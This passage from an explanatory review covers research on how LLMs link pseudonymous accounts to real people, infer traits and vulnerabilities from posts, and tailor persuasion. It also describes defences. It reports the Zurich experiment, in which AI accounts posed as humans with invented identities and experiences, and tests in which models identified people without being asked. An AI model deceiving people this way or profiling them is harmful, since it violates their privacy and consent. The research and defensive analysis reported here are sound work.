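In the last stage, *calibrate*, the LLM assesses how much confidence each match deserves. It either scores each match or compares matches two at a time, as in a tournament, until it has ranked them all. The attacker then picks a cutoff and discards everything below it, giving up some recall for precision.

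These methods rely mainly on what people say, but writing style can also help link accounts. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that adds measurements of style to the comparison.

### The experiments

To measure success, researchers have to know who owns the accounts, but unmasking people who want to stay anonymous would be unethical. Lermen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by taking people who had openly linked two accounts and removing the link, or by splitting one person's history in two and trying to match the halves.

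| Looking for | Among | Older method's recall at 99% precision | LLM recall at 90% precision | LLM recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | Everyone on the open web | Not tested | 67% | Not measured |
| 987 people with LinkedIn profiles | About 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| 9,781 Reddit film fans | The same people's posts in other film communities | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
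| 5,000 Reddit users, from their earlier comments | 10,000 sets of later comments | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The first experiment used a web-searching agent instead of the four stages. The researchers gave the agent a summary of each person's posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and asked it to work out who the person was. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, the results depended on what people wrote about. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, many of whom discussed software in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

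In the LinkedIn experiment, the reasoning stage accounted for most of the recall. At 99% precision, searching by embedding alone had a recall of 4.4%, compared with 45.1% for the full method. The 45.1% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the method gives only four or five wrong names in total at that setting, and one or two more would move the cutoff. A separate analysis of pool sizes in the same paper reports a recall of 33%.

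The film experiment has the lowest numbers because the LLM could use only people's opinions of films. It also shows most clearly that accounts are easier to link when they share more clues. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

In the last experiment, the researchers left a gap of a year between the earlier and later comments so that the LLM couldn't match people by the news they were discussing. This is a bit like someone abandoning one account and opening another. Everyone had written at least 100 comments both before and after the gap, far more than a typical user of a throwaway account writes.

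These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to stay anonymous. Somebody who puts a LinkedIn address on their Hacker News page isn't hiding, and may talk freely about their work. The researchers had an LLM delete names, links and usernames from the profiles, but it left in universities, local cafés and the names of colleagues. Both halves of a split history come from one account on one site, whereas a person's official and secret accounts may have little in common. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge all this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks even if recall doesn't. That is plausible, but precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all.

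### Bigger crowds and missing people

A larger pool of candidates contains more people who resemble Wendy by chance. Among 1,000 people she may be the only moth trapper with a sick father, but among a million there could be several. When Lermen and colleagues varied the size of the Hacker News pool, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Each tenfold increase lowered recall by about 9 percentage points. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but nobody has tested pools of that size.

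A more serious problem for the attacker is that the account's owner may not be among the candidates. Every target had a match in the experiments above that compared one set of profiles with another. Suppose a fraudster has 10,000 pseudonymous accounts and a list of named people. When an account's owner is on the list, his program gives the right name 50% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time. When the owner isn't on the list, it still gives a wrong name 2% of the time.

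| | All 10,000 owners on the list | Only 100 owners on the list | Only 100 on the list, stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right names | 5,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong names | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| Precision | 96% | 20% | 91% |

The program is equally good in the first two columns, but four out of five names it gives in the second are wrong, because nearly all of the wrong names come from the 9,900 accounts it should have left unmatched. The third column shows the results if a stricter cutoff reduces correct answers to 20% and wrong ones to 0.02%. The names are reliable again, but the fraudster finds only 20 of the 100.

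Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F). Here π is the share of accounts whose owners are on the list, T is recall, M is the share of those accounts that get a wrong name, and F is the share of the other accounts that get any name. When π is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on F.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method would still find about 9% of findable people at 90% precision. This estimate is much less certain than it sounds. By the formula, it requires F (the share of accounts without a match that still get a name) to be about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even if none of those got a name, F could be as high as 6 in 10,000, and then more than 98% of the names would be wrong.

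Someone interested only in Wendy can often check a match himself, for instance by looking for the same moth photographs. A fraudster working through thousands of accounts can't check them all. If he gets a name wrong, he may only waste a message, but if a government or an employer acts on a wrong name, an innocent person suffers.

### Tests on interviews

The closest thing to a test on people who really were anonymous used 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, which Anthropic published in December 2025 with identifying details removed. Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported that ordinary LLMs with web search could link 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works, which sometimes pointed to a single author. Lermen and colleagues then judged that they had identified 9 of 33 scientists and got 2 wrong. Nobody can be sure of these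 counts because the true identities are not public.

Scientists who describe their published research are unusually easy to find. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in other jobs, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to an ordinary person's risk than any of the Hacker News figures, though it leaves out correct matches that the researchers couldn't verify.

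Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They had an LLM write 822 fictional interviews using facts about real people who had taken questions from the public on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of these people. An attacker could keep only the answers that the models themselves rated as highly confident, which raised precision for the six strongest set-ups from 18–45% to 89–97%.

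The agents struggled most with finding the right page. Once the person's name turned up in the search results, they identified the person 91% of the time, but even with the best set-up the name turned up for only 53% of interviews. That difficulty should help Wendy, who has just one account in her own name. Three models also identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching, from what they had learned in training, which again is more of a risk for people with a public presence than for Wendy.

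Paleka and colleagues had AI agents and professional investigators answer intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. The agents did as well at one-eighteenth of the cost, $16 against nearly $300 according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). One agent worked out a volunteer's home address from the name of his family's email domain. A fuller dossier cost about $100, and the volunteers' median estimate was that a person would have needed 30 hours to compile theirs. A petty criminal could now afford such an investigation of Wendy, but it is still too expensive to run on everyone.

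### Defences against linking

Organisations that publish interviews or chats usually remove names first, but a combination of ordinary details can still identify people. Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their interviews, chosen because at least one model had already identified the person. Software that masks names and places reduced the models' average success rate only from 75% to 62%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34%, but this ruins the text for many uses, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

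Rewriting identifying details protects people better than masking names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a system that uses a web-searching LLM to find details that could identify a person, then masks those passages and writes vaguer replacements. It was tested on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had previously traced to a person or a small group. After rewriting, three attacking models identified 0 to 7 of them, depending on the model, compared with 26 to 40 after ordinary name masking. The rewritten interviews kept roughly three-quarters of the information a researcher might want. Wendy could make her own posts vaguer in the same way, but other moth enthusiasts want to know exactly where and when she saw something.

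AI companies can train their models to refuse, or they can watch for suspicious use. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about these measures because each stage of their method looks like innocent summarising or ranking. A model may also identify someone without being asked to. In Ko and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 did so in 16 of 20 cases where the task was harmless. In Wen and Li's tests, instructions not to identify anyone cut the average success rate to 22%, but one model that named nobody had still come across the person's name in 62% of the interviews. An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model can leave such instructions out, and two of the five best set-ups in those tests used freely downloadable models.

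A forum's limits on bulk downloads would hinder someone comparing 89,000 accounts. They would do little against an agent that starts from Wendy's posts and looks for her through a search engine, which has already collected the possible matches.

Lermen told the Substack newsletter wjamesau that people should ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts, because if so, an LLM probably can too. His co-author Joshua Swanson recommends using new accounts for sensitive questions. The experiments suggest this will work only if the new account has little in common with the old one. Reddit users who wrote hundreds of comments about the same interests were often easy to match across a year's gap, while film fans whose accounts had only one film in common rarely were. So Wendy could ask about Parkinson's disease from a new account that never mentions moths or the 7:14,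 and stop using it once she has her answer.

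## Inferring traits and vulnerabilities from what someone wrote

Someone who has identified Wendy and wants to influence her still has to work out what she is like. Her posts contain clues to facts about her, such as her age, job and home town. They may also reveal her personality and values, which change slowly, and her current state, such as whether she is lonely, grieving or short of money. LLMs are good at inferring facts and much worse at inferring personality. Temporary states would be the most useful to a manipulator, but there is less evidence that LLMs can detect them.

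### Age, home and other facts

An LLM can infer many facts by noticing details that are common in one place or generation and rare elsewhere. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complained about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for this unusual traffic manoeuvre. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), someone remembers watching the Asian Games after school in 2010, which suggests an age of about 28 to 33 now. The same example treats buying karak (a spiced tea) and snacks as a sign that the writer is male, which is a much weaker inference. In Wendy's case, the 7:14 narrows down her railway line, the moths she catches narrow down the region, and her father's Parkinson's disease suggests she is middle-aged.

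Staab and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how well LLMs infer personal attributes from text. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the comments of 520 Reddit users and recording what they could infer about eight attributes. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (98%) and least accurate for income (63%), with location at 86% and age at 78%. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than a human reader.

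Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the answers were true, so these percentages measure agreement with a careful human reader. The researchers also chose communities where people tend to reveal personal details, and they dropped any answer they weren't fairly certain of. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could match most of a human profiler's answers, but not that a stranger could learn 85% of what he wants to know about a typical user.

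Two studies from 2026 used facts that people had supplied themselves. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 208 Reddit users who displayed their age and sex in a tag beside their username. After removing comments that directly stated either fact, it tested a system that uses GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and traces each guess to particular posts. The system's guesses were right 84.6% of the time. On the 143 users whose histories every method could handle, giving GPT-4o the whole history was more accurate than using the system (94.8% against 85.3%). The marking was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it included the true age.

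In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users described themselves directly, for example as a single mother. They then had Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta, guess users' traits from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with *F1*, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, respectively.

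The model was much less accurate for some groups than others. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Its written explanations show why. It tended to take technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. If Wendy asked a chatbot how to wire the lamp in her moth trap, this model might well classify her as a man in his thirties. A stronger model may make fewer of these mistakes, but even a model with a good average score can make large errors about particular groups.

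Precise facts are also harder to infer than broad ones. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) compared how well models could guess people's occupations from 50 tweets, and some did well on broad categories of work but worse on narrower ones.

### Personality

Few details point to a personality trait as clearly as a mention of a hook turn points to Melbourne. An LLM might take Wendy's neatly dated moth records as a sign of conscientiousness, her patience with beginners as agreeableness, and her worries about her father as neuroticism. But she could keep careful moth records and still be careless with paperwork, and most people would worry about a father with Parkinson's.

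Before LLMs, the best-known attempts used Facebook likes, as Cambridge Analytica did. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Thore Graepel trained a statistical model on the likes of about 58,000 volunteers, many of whom had also taken a personality questionnaire. Its predictions correlated with people's own answers at between 0.29 for conscientiousness and 0.43 for openness. The comparison with coworkers and friends mentioned earlier comes from a second study, in 2015. The friends in that study only filled in a ten-item questionnaire about the person, so the comparison may understate what they knew.

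An LLM can attempt the same task without any special training. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked for scores on the Big Five. The average correlation with the users' own questionnaire scores was 0.29, and the models achieved much of that accuracy with only 20 updates. Earlier models trained specifically to infer personality from Facebook posts averaged 0.37. For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends, which correlated with the users' own scores at about 0.30.

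### What a correlation of 0.3 means

A correlation of 0.3 between predicted and actual scores means that the predictions explain 9% of the variance in people's scores, because the share explained is the square of the correlation. Knowing the prediction reduces the typical error in guessing someone's score by only about 5%, because the error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95.

If predicted scores have a correlation of 0.3 with actual scores, they place about 60 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. More generally, if predicted and actual scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance of placing someone on the correct side is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

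The formula follows from plotting each person as a point, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the part of their score that the prediction misses on the vertical axis, both in standard units. The points form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction. Each person's actual score is r times the horizontal coordinate plus √(1 − r²) times the vertical one, so people whose actual score is average lie on a line at an angle of arcsin(r) to the horizontal axis. People whose predicted score is average lie on the vertical axis. These two lines cut the cloud into four wedges. The prediction is on the correct side of the median in two of them, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing their total angle by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

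For r = 0.3, arcsin(r) is about 0.305, so the chance is 0.597.

Someone who can choose his targets does rather better. Suppose an advertiser picks the 10% of a large population with the highest predicted extraversion. If predicted and actual extraversion have a correlation of 0.3, about 71% of the people he picks will be more extraverted than the median person. But someone interested only in Wendy has to accept whatever prediction he gets for her, which may well be close to average.

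### Weaker and stronger results

Later studies have found both weaker and stronger correlations. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three models on interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model got above 0.15 on any other trait. When the researchers gave a model only about 100 words or word fragments from each interview, most correlations fell below 0.06.

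The correlations may be weak partly because participants took a ten-question personality test with only two questions per trait. Random errors in such a short test lower every correlation with it. Also, none of the three models was among the strongest available at the time.

*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models could tell if a text showed each of the Big Five traits. Only 13 of the 135 experiments passed a fairly low bar, an F1 of at least 0.5 both for texts that showed the trait and for those that didn't. We can conclude little from this about archives of a person's writing, because four of the models were small and the Reddit part of the test used single posts, typically about 25 words long.

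Chats on some subjects may reveal more about personality than chats on others. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, who also took a standard personality test, according to Euronews' *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026). They trained a small language model to sort people into three levels of each trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases, most notably for extraversion, where its accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one in three, the model was right about 48% of the time.

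The strongest results come from chats designed to reveal personality. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot ask people 20 questions, such as whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, but only 33 people took part, so the true value behind the 0.38 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. In a 600-person experiment reviewed by Di Cursi and colleagues, average correlations reached about 0.44 when the chatbot was designed to assess personality, and were lowest when it acted as a neutral assistant.

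| What the model had | Correlation with questionnaire | Variance explained | Correct half, out of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes (2013) | 0.29 to 0.43 | 8% to 18% | 59 to 64 |
| 200 Facebook posts | 0.29 on average | 8% | 59 |
| One interview | 0.25 at most | 6% at most | 58 at most |
| Twenty guided chats | 0.38 to 0.58 | 14% to 34% | 62 to 70 |

All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably do better, though it's unclear by how much. On the Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4 averaged 0.31, a small gain given how much more capable GPT-4 was in general. Specially trained models and Facebook friends did not do much better either. This suggests that ordinary posts contain only limited information about personality, and that a profiler might gain more by asking Wendy good questions than by switching to a better model.

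### Why artificial tests can flatter the models

Real post histories with reliable answers about their authors are hard to get, so researchers often invent people instead. In *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM made up profiles for 50 fictional social media users. It then planned which facts would leak, divided each fact into clues, such as a corner of a map in a delivery screenshot, and wrote posts containing those clues. In the finished test, 63% of the leaked facts require clues from more than one post, but that figure results from the LLM's plan and doesn't measure how often real people reveal facts this way.

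A test like this includes clues to the answer for every question it scores. If Wendy were fictional, her creator would have decided she was an introvert and made sure something in her posts showed it. The real Wendy may have written nothing that shows whether she is one. The clues in the test also tend to match the associations LLMs have learned, because an LLM wrote them.

Other tests use real posts but ask hired readers to judge the author's personality. A model can then score well by matching the readers' judgements, even if those judgements are wrong. Zhu and colleagues criticise earlier personality research for relying on both shortcuts.

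Artificial tests aren't always easier than tests on real users. The best system in Peng and colleagues' test scored only 0.55 out of 1 on a scale that gives more credit for precise answers and sensitive facts. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o did about as well on real Reddit users as on fictional ones, though the real test covered only age and sex. The gap between artificial and real tests is probably wider for personality, which a real author may barely express.

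### Loneliness, debt and low mood

People often say how they are feeling, so a model doesn't have to infer it. Zaman and Garimella used an LLM to classify 1.24 million ChatGPT messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Their percentages imply that of every 1,000 messages, about 40 revealed something about the user's mood, state of mind or personality, 20 something about money, and 5 something about mental health. The company that runs Wendy's chatbot might therefore only have to look up what she has told the chatbot.

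Someone who has only a person's forum posts has to rely on indirect signs of vulnerability. The person might mention skipping meals or putting off a bill, write "I" where they used to write "we", or start posting at three in the morning. These signs can mean a lot or nothing. For example, a person who posts at that hour may be up trapping moths.

In the 2013 study of Facebook likes, predictions of life satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's answers, well below that for any of the Big Five traits. The researchers suggested that answers to such questions vary with mood, while likes build up over a long time. In *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses*, Cutler and Kulis (2018) later tried to predict 20 characteristics, including life satisfaction, from what people wrote.

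In 2018 a team led by Johannes Eichstaedt used medical records to test whether Facebook posts could predict depression. They analysed the posts of 683 American hospital patients, 114 of whom had been diagnosed with depression. Using only posts from before the diagnosis, their program gave a depressed patient a higher score than one who wasn't depressed 69% of the time. Most people are not depressed, so false alarms are a problem here, as they are in linking accounts.

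Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 are depressed, a rate close to the World Health Organization's estimate for adults worldwide. A profiler sets the program's cutoff so that it wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, or 95 people. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a program as accurate as Eichstaedt's would correctly flag about 14 of the 50. Only 13% of the people it flagged would be depressed, though that is better than the 5% he would get by picking people at random. For a problem that affects one person in five, 41% of the flags would be right.

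Researchers have tested guesses about income more often than guesses about debt. GPT-4 was least accurate on income in Staab and colleagues' test, although there were only 40 examples. For 212 Indian participants in Zaman and Garimella's study, the model scored 0.56 on household income from ChatGPT histories and 0.62 from Google searches. Even a perfect guess about income wouldn't show whether someone was in financial trouble, since people on good salaries also fall behind on their mortgages.

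In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model had inferred about them from their own histories. One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Her reaction shows that such a guess can be right, but not how often the model would infer the same about someone with plenty of friends.

A profiler can check a guess like this by writing to Wendy and asking how her father is doing. He can learn more from her reply than from six years of posts.

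### Errors peculiar to archives

Even an excellent reader can misjudge someone from their archive, because people don't write online to give a balanced account of themselves. Wendy wrote three angry posts about her energy supplier and none about the hundreds of days when nothing went wrong. She is more cheerful on the moth forum than at home because other members go there to talk about moths. In *AI and My Values* (2026), only 8 of the 20 people asked said that reading all of a stranger's private messages would let them know that person well. One of the 8 added that it depends on whom the person is talking to.

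Irony also makes traits harder to infer. An LLM will probably recognize the sarcasm if Wendy writes that she is thrilled to see the 7:14 cancelled again. It may be less reliable when members of a forum all claim to despise butterflies as a running joke.

Old posts can mislead even if they were true when written. The energy company may have refunded Wendy years ago, in which case a message about the disputed bill would just puzzle her. Her father may have died since she last mentioned him. Political views and personalities change more slowly, but a student's posts can still be a poor guide to the same person at 40.

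Chat histories have problems of their own, as participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study found. One had pasted in a job advertisement, and the model treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another saw someone else's name attached to their profile. A third had made a request once, and the model described it as a habit. If Wendy, a carer in her forties, lets her nephew use her account to revise for a chemistry exam, her profile might mix his details with hers.

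A longer history gives a model more evidence but doesn't correct every error. In Zaman and Garimella's study, when the model guessed a user's gender or country correctly, the guess typically settled within the first 5% of the user's history, while age typically took 70%. If a model treats technical questions as a sign that the writer is a man, more technical questions from a woman will only make it more confident that she is a man.

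Running the model again won't expose these mistakes either. Zhu and colleagues repeated their personality predictions three times and got nearly the same scores, though those scores had little to do with the participants' own. A profiler also has no standard correction to apply, because studies have found different biases. Peters and Matz found that GPT-4 made people seem more neurotic and less agreeable than they said they were, while Di Cursi and colleagues cite several studies in which models tended to describe people flatteringly.

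### Removing the clues

The simplest defence is to remove names, places, dates and other obvious details. Staab and colleagues tested a commercial Microsoft tool that does this. After the tool had removed every place name it detected, GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. The tool worked best where people had stated things openly. A tool of this kind would delete "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with the city. Across several attributes, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest examples, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest.

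Deleting the most revealing posts can help somewhat. Khan and colleagues' system typically traced a guess about someone's age or sex to about 3% of their posts. The researchers took 30 Reddit users whose age and sex the system had guessed correctly, deleted the posts behind each guess, and ran the system again. It was still right 73% of the time, compared with 88% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. Long histories usually contain other clues to the same fact, so Wendy would probably have to check and delete several times.

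An LLM can also rewrite posts to make them vaguer. The rewriting system described earlier, which protected most interviewees from identification, should also make it harder to infer facts such as someone's employer or home town. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) proposes a defence aimed directly at this kind of inference. But rewriting probably couldn't hide Wendy's personality or her worry about her father without removing most of what she wanted to say.

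She also can't count on AI companies to refuse such requests. In Staab and colleagues' 2023 tests, models from four developers refused 0% to 11% of requests to profile someone, and some of those refusals may have been reactions to upsetting topics in the comments. Developers may have tightened their rules since then, but a profiler can still use a freely downloadable model, as Zaman and Garimella did.

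### What people accept

People seem to mind some inferences much more than others. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, 18 participants rated 215 inferences about themselves. They had picked half of these because they stood out, and the system had picked the other half as especially sensitive. Participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which they rated 1.7 on average.

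Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate. Their judgement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a questionnaire or a medical record would be, because people readily recognise themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone. For about one in seven of the inferences they judged accurate, participants thought the system had no good reason to know the information. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions.

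Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.8 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it, and 2.3 when outside apps used it to take actions for the user. Several participants felt they had made a bargain with the company in return for a useful service. These were regular ChatGPT users who had volunteered to see their own profiles, so other people may be less comfortable. Wendy has made no such bargain with a stranger who reads her forum posts, and she will not see the profile he makes of her.

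## Whether tailoring a message to a profile makes it more persuasive

In most experiments with LLMs, tailoring an already good message to the reader's profile has made it little or no more persuasive. A profiler who has worked out that Wendy resents her energy supplier and worries about her father might therefore gain little by writing to her with both in mind, compared with sending her a good generic message. A few experiments have found larger gains, and some suggest that a message tailored to the wrong profile is less persuasive than a generic one.

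### From profile to message

Suppose a campaign wants Wendy to support higher benefits for carers. It could use her profile to choose an argument, such as telling her that carers who cut their working hours lose pension savings, and leaving out the benefits to hospitals. It could also appeal to particular values, describing the policy to someone who hates being overcharged as fair treatment, and to someone more traditional as a duty to one's parents. It could match her tone, which on the forum is dry and exact. And it could choose who seems to be speaking, such as a doctor or another carer. An LLM can pretend to be a carer, though an honest campaign would have to find a real one.

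In most of the experiments below, researchers gave an LLM some facts about a person and told it to persuade them. This relies on the LLM's own idea of what such people find convincing, which may be wrong. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) cites earlier research in which LLMs often predicted poorly what would persuade people. A slower method is to test many messages on many people, then send each person the one that worked best on people like them. The paper also cites a study by Ben Tappin and others in which targeting messages by a few demographic facts was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message.

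### What to compare a tailored message with

To find out what tailoring adds, researchers have to compare a personalised message with a generic one by an equally good writer. Suppose people's average support for carers' benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 50 if they read nothing, 53 after a message by a human, 58 after a generic message by an LLM, and 59 after a personalised one. Personalising the LLM's message added only 1 point, but someone could truthfully report that personalised AI messages raised support by 9 points, or had three times the effect of human messages.

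Published figures often combine the effect of personalization with other effects. In an experiment by Timm and colleagues with 33 people, an LLM that used personal data and made-up statistics in a debate had a 51% chance of shifting someone's opinion, compared with 32% for a text written by a human. Only the LLM could reply to participants, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the personal data.

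Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed people advertisements tailored to their personality type, some written by an LLM and some by human experts. People preferred the LLM's version 51.1% of the time, which suggests LLMs tailor advertisements about as well as experts do. Because both versions were tailored, the study doesn't show whether tailoring helps. Even without personalisation, LLMs are roughly as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between LLMs and humans, though results varied widely between studies.

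### The University of Zurich experiment

The experiment closest to Wendy's situation took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies from accounts that posed as ordinary members.

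*Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous summary of the results, describes the procedure. A program assigned each new post at random to one of three groups. In the generic group, the models saw only the post. In the personalised group, an LLM read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The models that wrote the replies could use those guesses. In the third group, a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas imitated the forum's style. For every post, the AI wrote 16 replies and an LLM judge chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply, which was posted after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

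The researchers replied to 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were not later deleted. Personalised replies won a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, replies in the forum's style 9.0%, and direct replies by human members 2.7%.

The experiment became famous for its comparison with humans, but that comparison is weak evidence about profiling. Personalised replies did nearly seven times as well as human ones, but generic replies also did six times as well. Each AI reply was also chosen as the best of 16 drafts, and most members presumably didn't write that many. Personalised replies beat generic ones, the more relevant comparison here, by only 1.2 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 160 posts, and the true effect of personalising could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points worse to nearly 10 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting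 a real gap of 1.2 points, the researchers would have needed about 16,000 posts in each group.

More than half of the posts were deleted, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. If one kind of reply made people more likely to delete their posts, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

The experiment also used very little of each person's archive. The LLM read up to 100 posts and comments but passed on only five labels. For Wendy these might have been "woman, forties, white, England, centre-left", with nothing about her father, the moths or the energy supplier. The experiment therefore tested whether demographic guesses help, but not what a model could do with the rest of a person's posts.

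### The deception and its consequences

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules prohibit undisclosed bots. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, members never said they suspected that an AI had written the replies.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the aftermath of the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Members objected to the profiling, the lack of consent and the false identities. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the preprint was taken offline, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

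The moderators also released the AI's comments. Jaidka and Ahmed had an LLM label 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity in the first person. The labels for these claims covered professions, such as trauma counsellor, and experiences, such as being an immigrant or a survivor. In 65%, the AI appealed to personal experience it can't have had. About 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. About 93% contained disagreement, which is unsurprising on a forum where direct replies have to challenge the post.

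The labels also show that 46% of the comments referred to somebody's identity. That count includes passing mentions of groups such as "teenagers" and "American tourists", so it doesn't measure how often the AI used a profile. The release doesn't indicate which comments were personalised, so outsiders can't compare them with the rest. It does show that the AI often tailored the apparent speaker to the argument. Jaidka and Ahmed think this matters as much as tailoring the message to its reader. An invented carer might persuade Wendy even if the AI knew nothing about her beyond the post it was answering.

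### Two large tests on political opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on how well 19 LLMs could change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The experiments were large enough to detect very small effects. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which typically lasted about nine minutes.

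The researchers tried three ways of personalising. The simplest was to give the LLM the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. Another was to train the LLM on conversations along with this information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. The most elaborate used a second model, trained on the same data, to choose the reply that seemed most likely to persuade that person from several options. On average, personalising added 0.43 points, give or take about 0.2. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

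Conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, so personalising accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Telling the LLM to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Conversations moved opinions about 3 points more than a 200-word message did.

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments described themselves, so the LLM had better information than a profiler who has to guess. But the participants didn't provide years of posts, so the experiments didn't test what an LLM could learn from them.

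In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 challenge the existing views of 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on school education. Each person received a generic message, a message tailored to their survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. Most of these approaches shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did no better than the generic one. The study couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points, so its result is compatible with the 0.43-point difference that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

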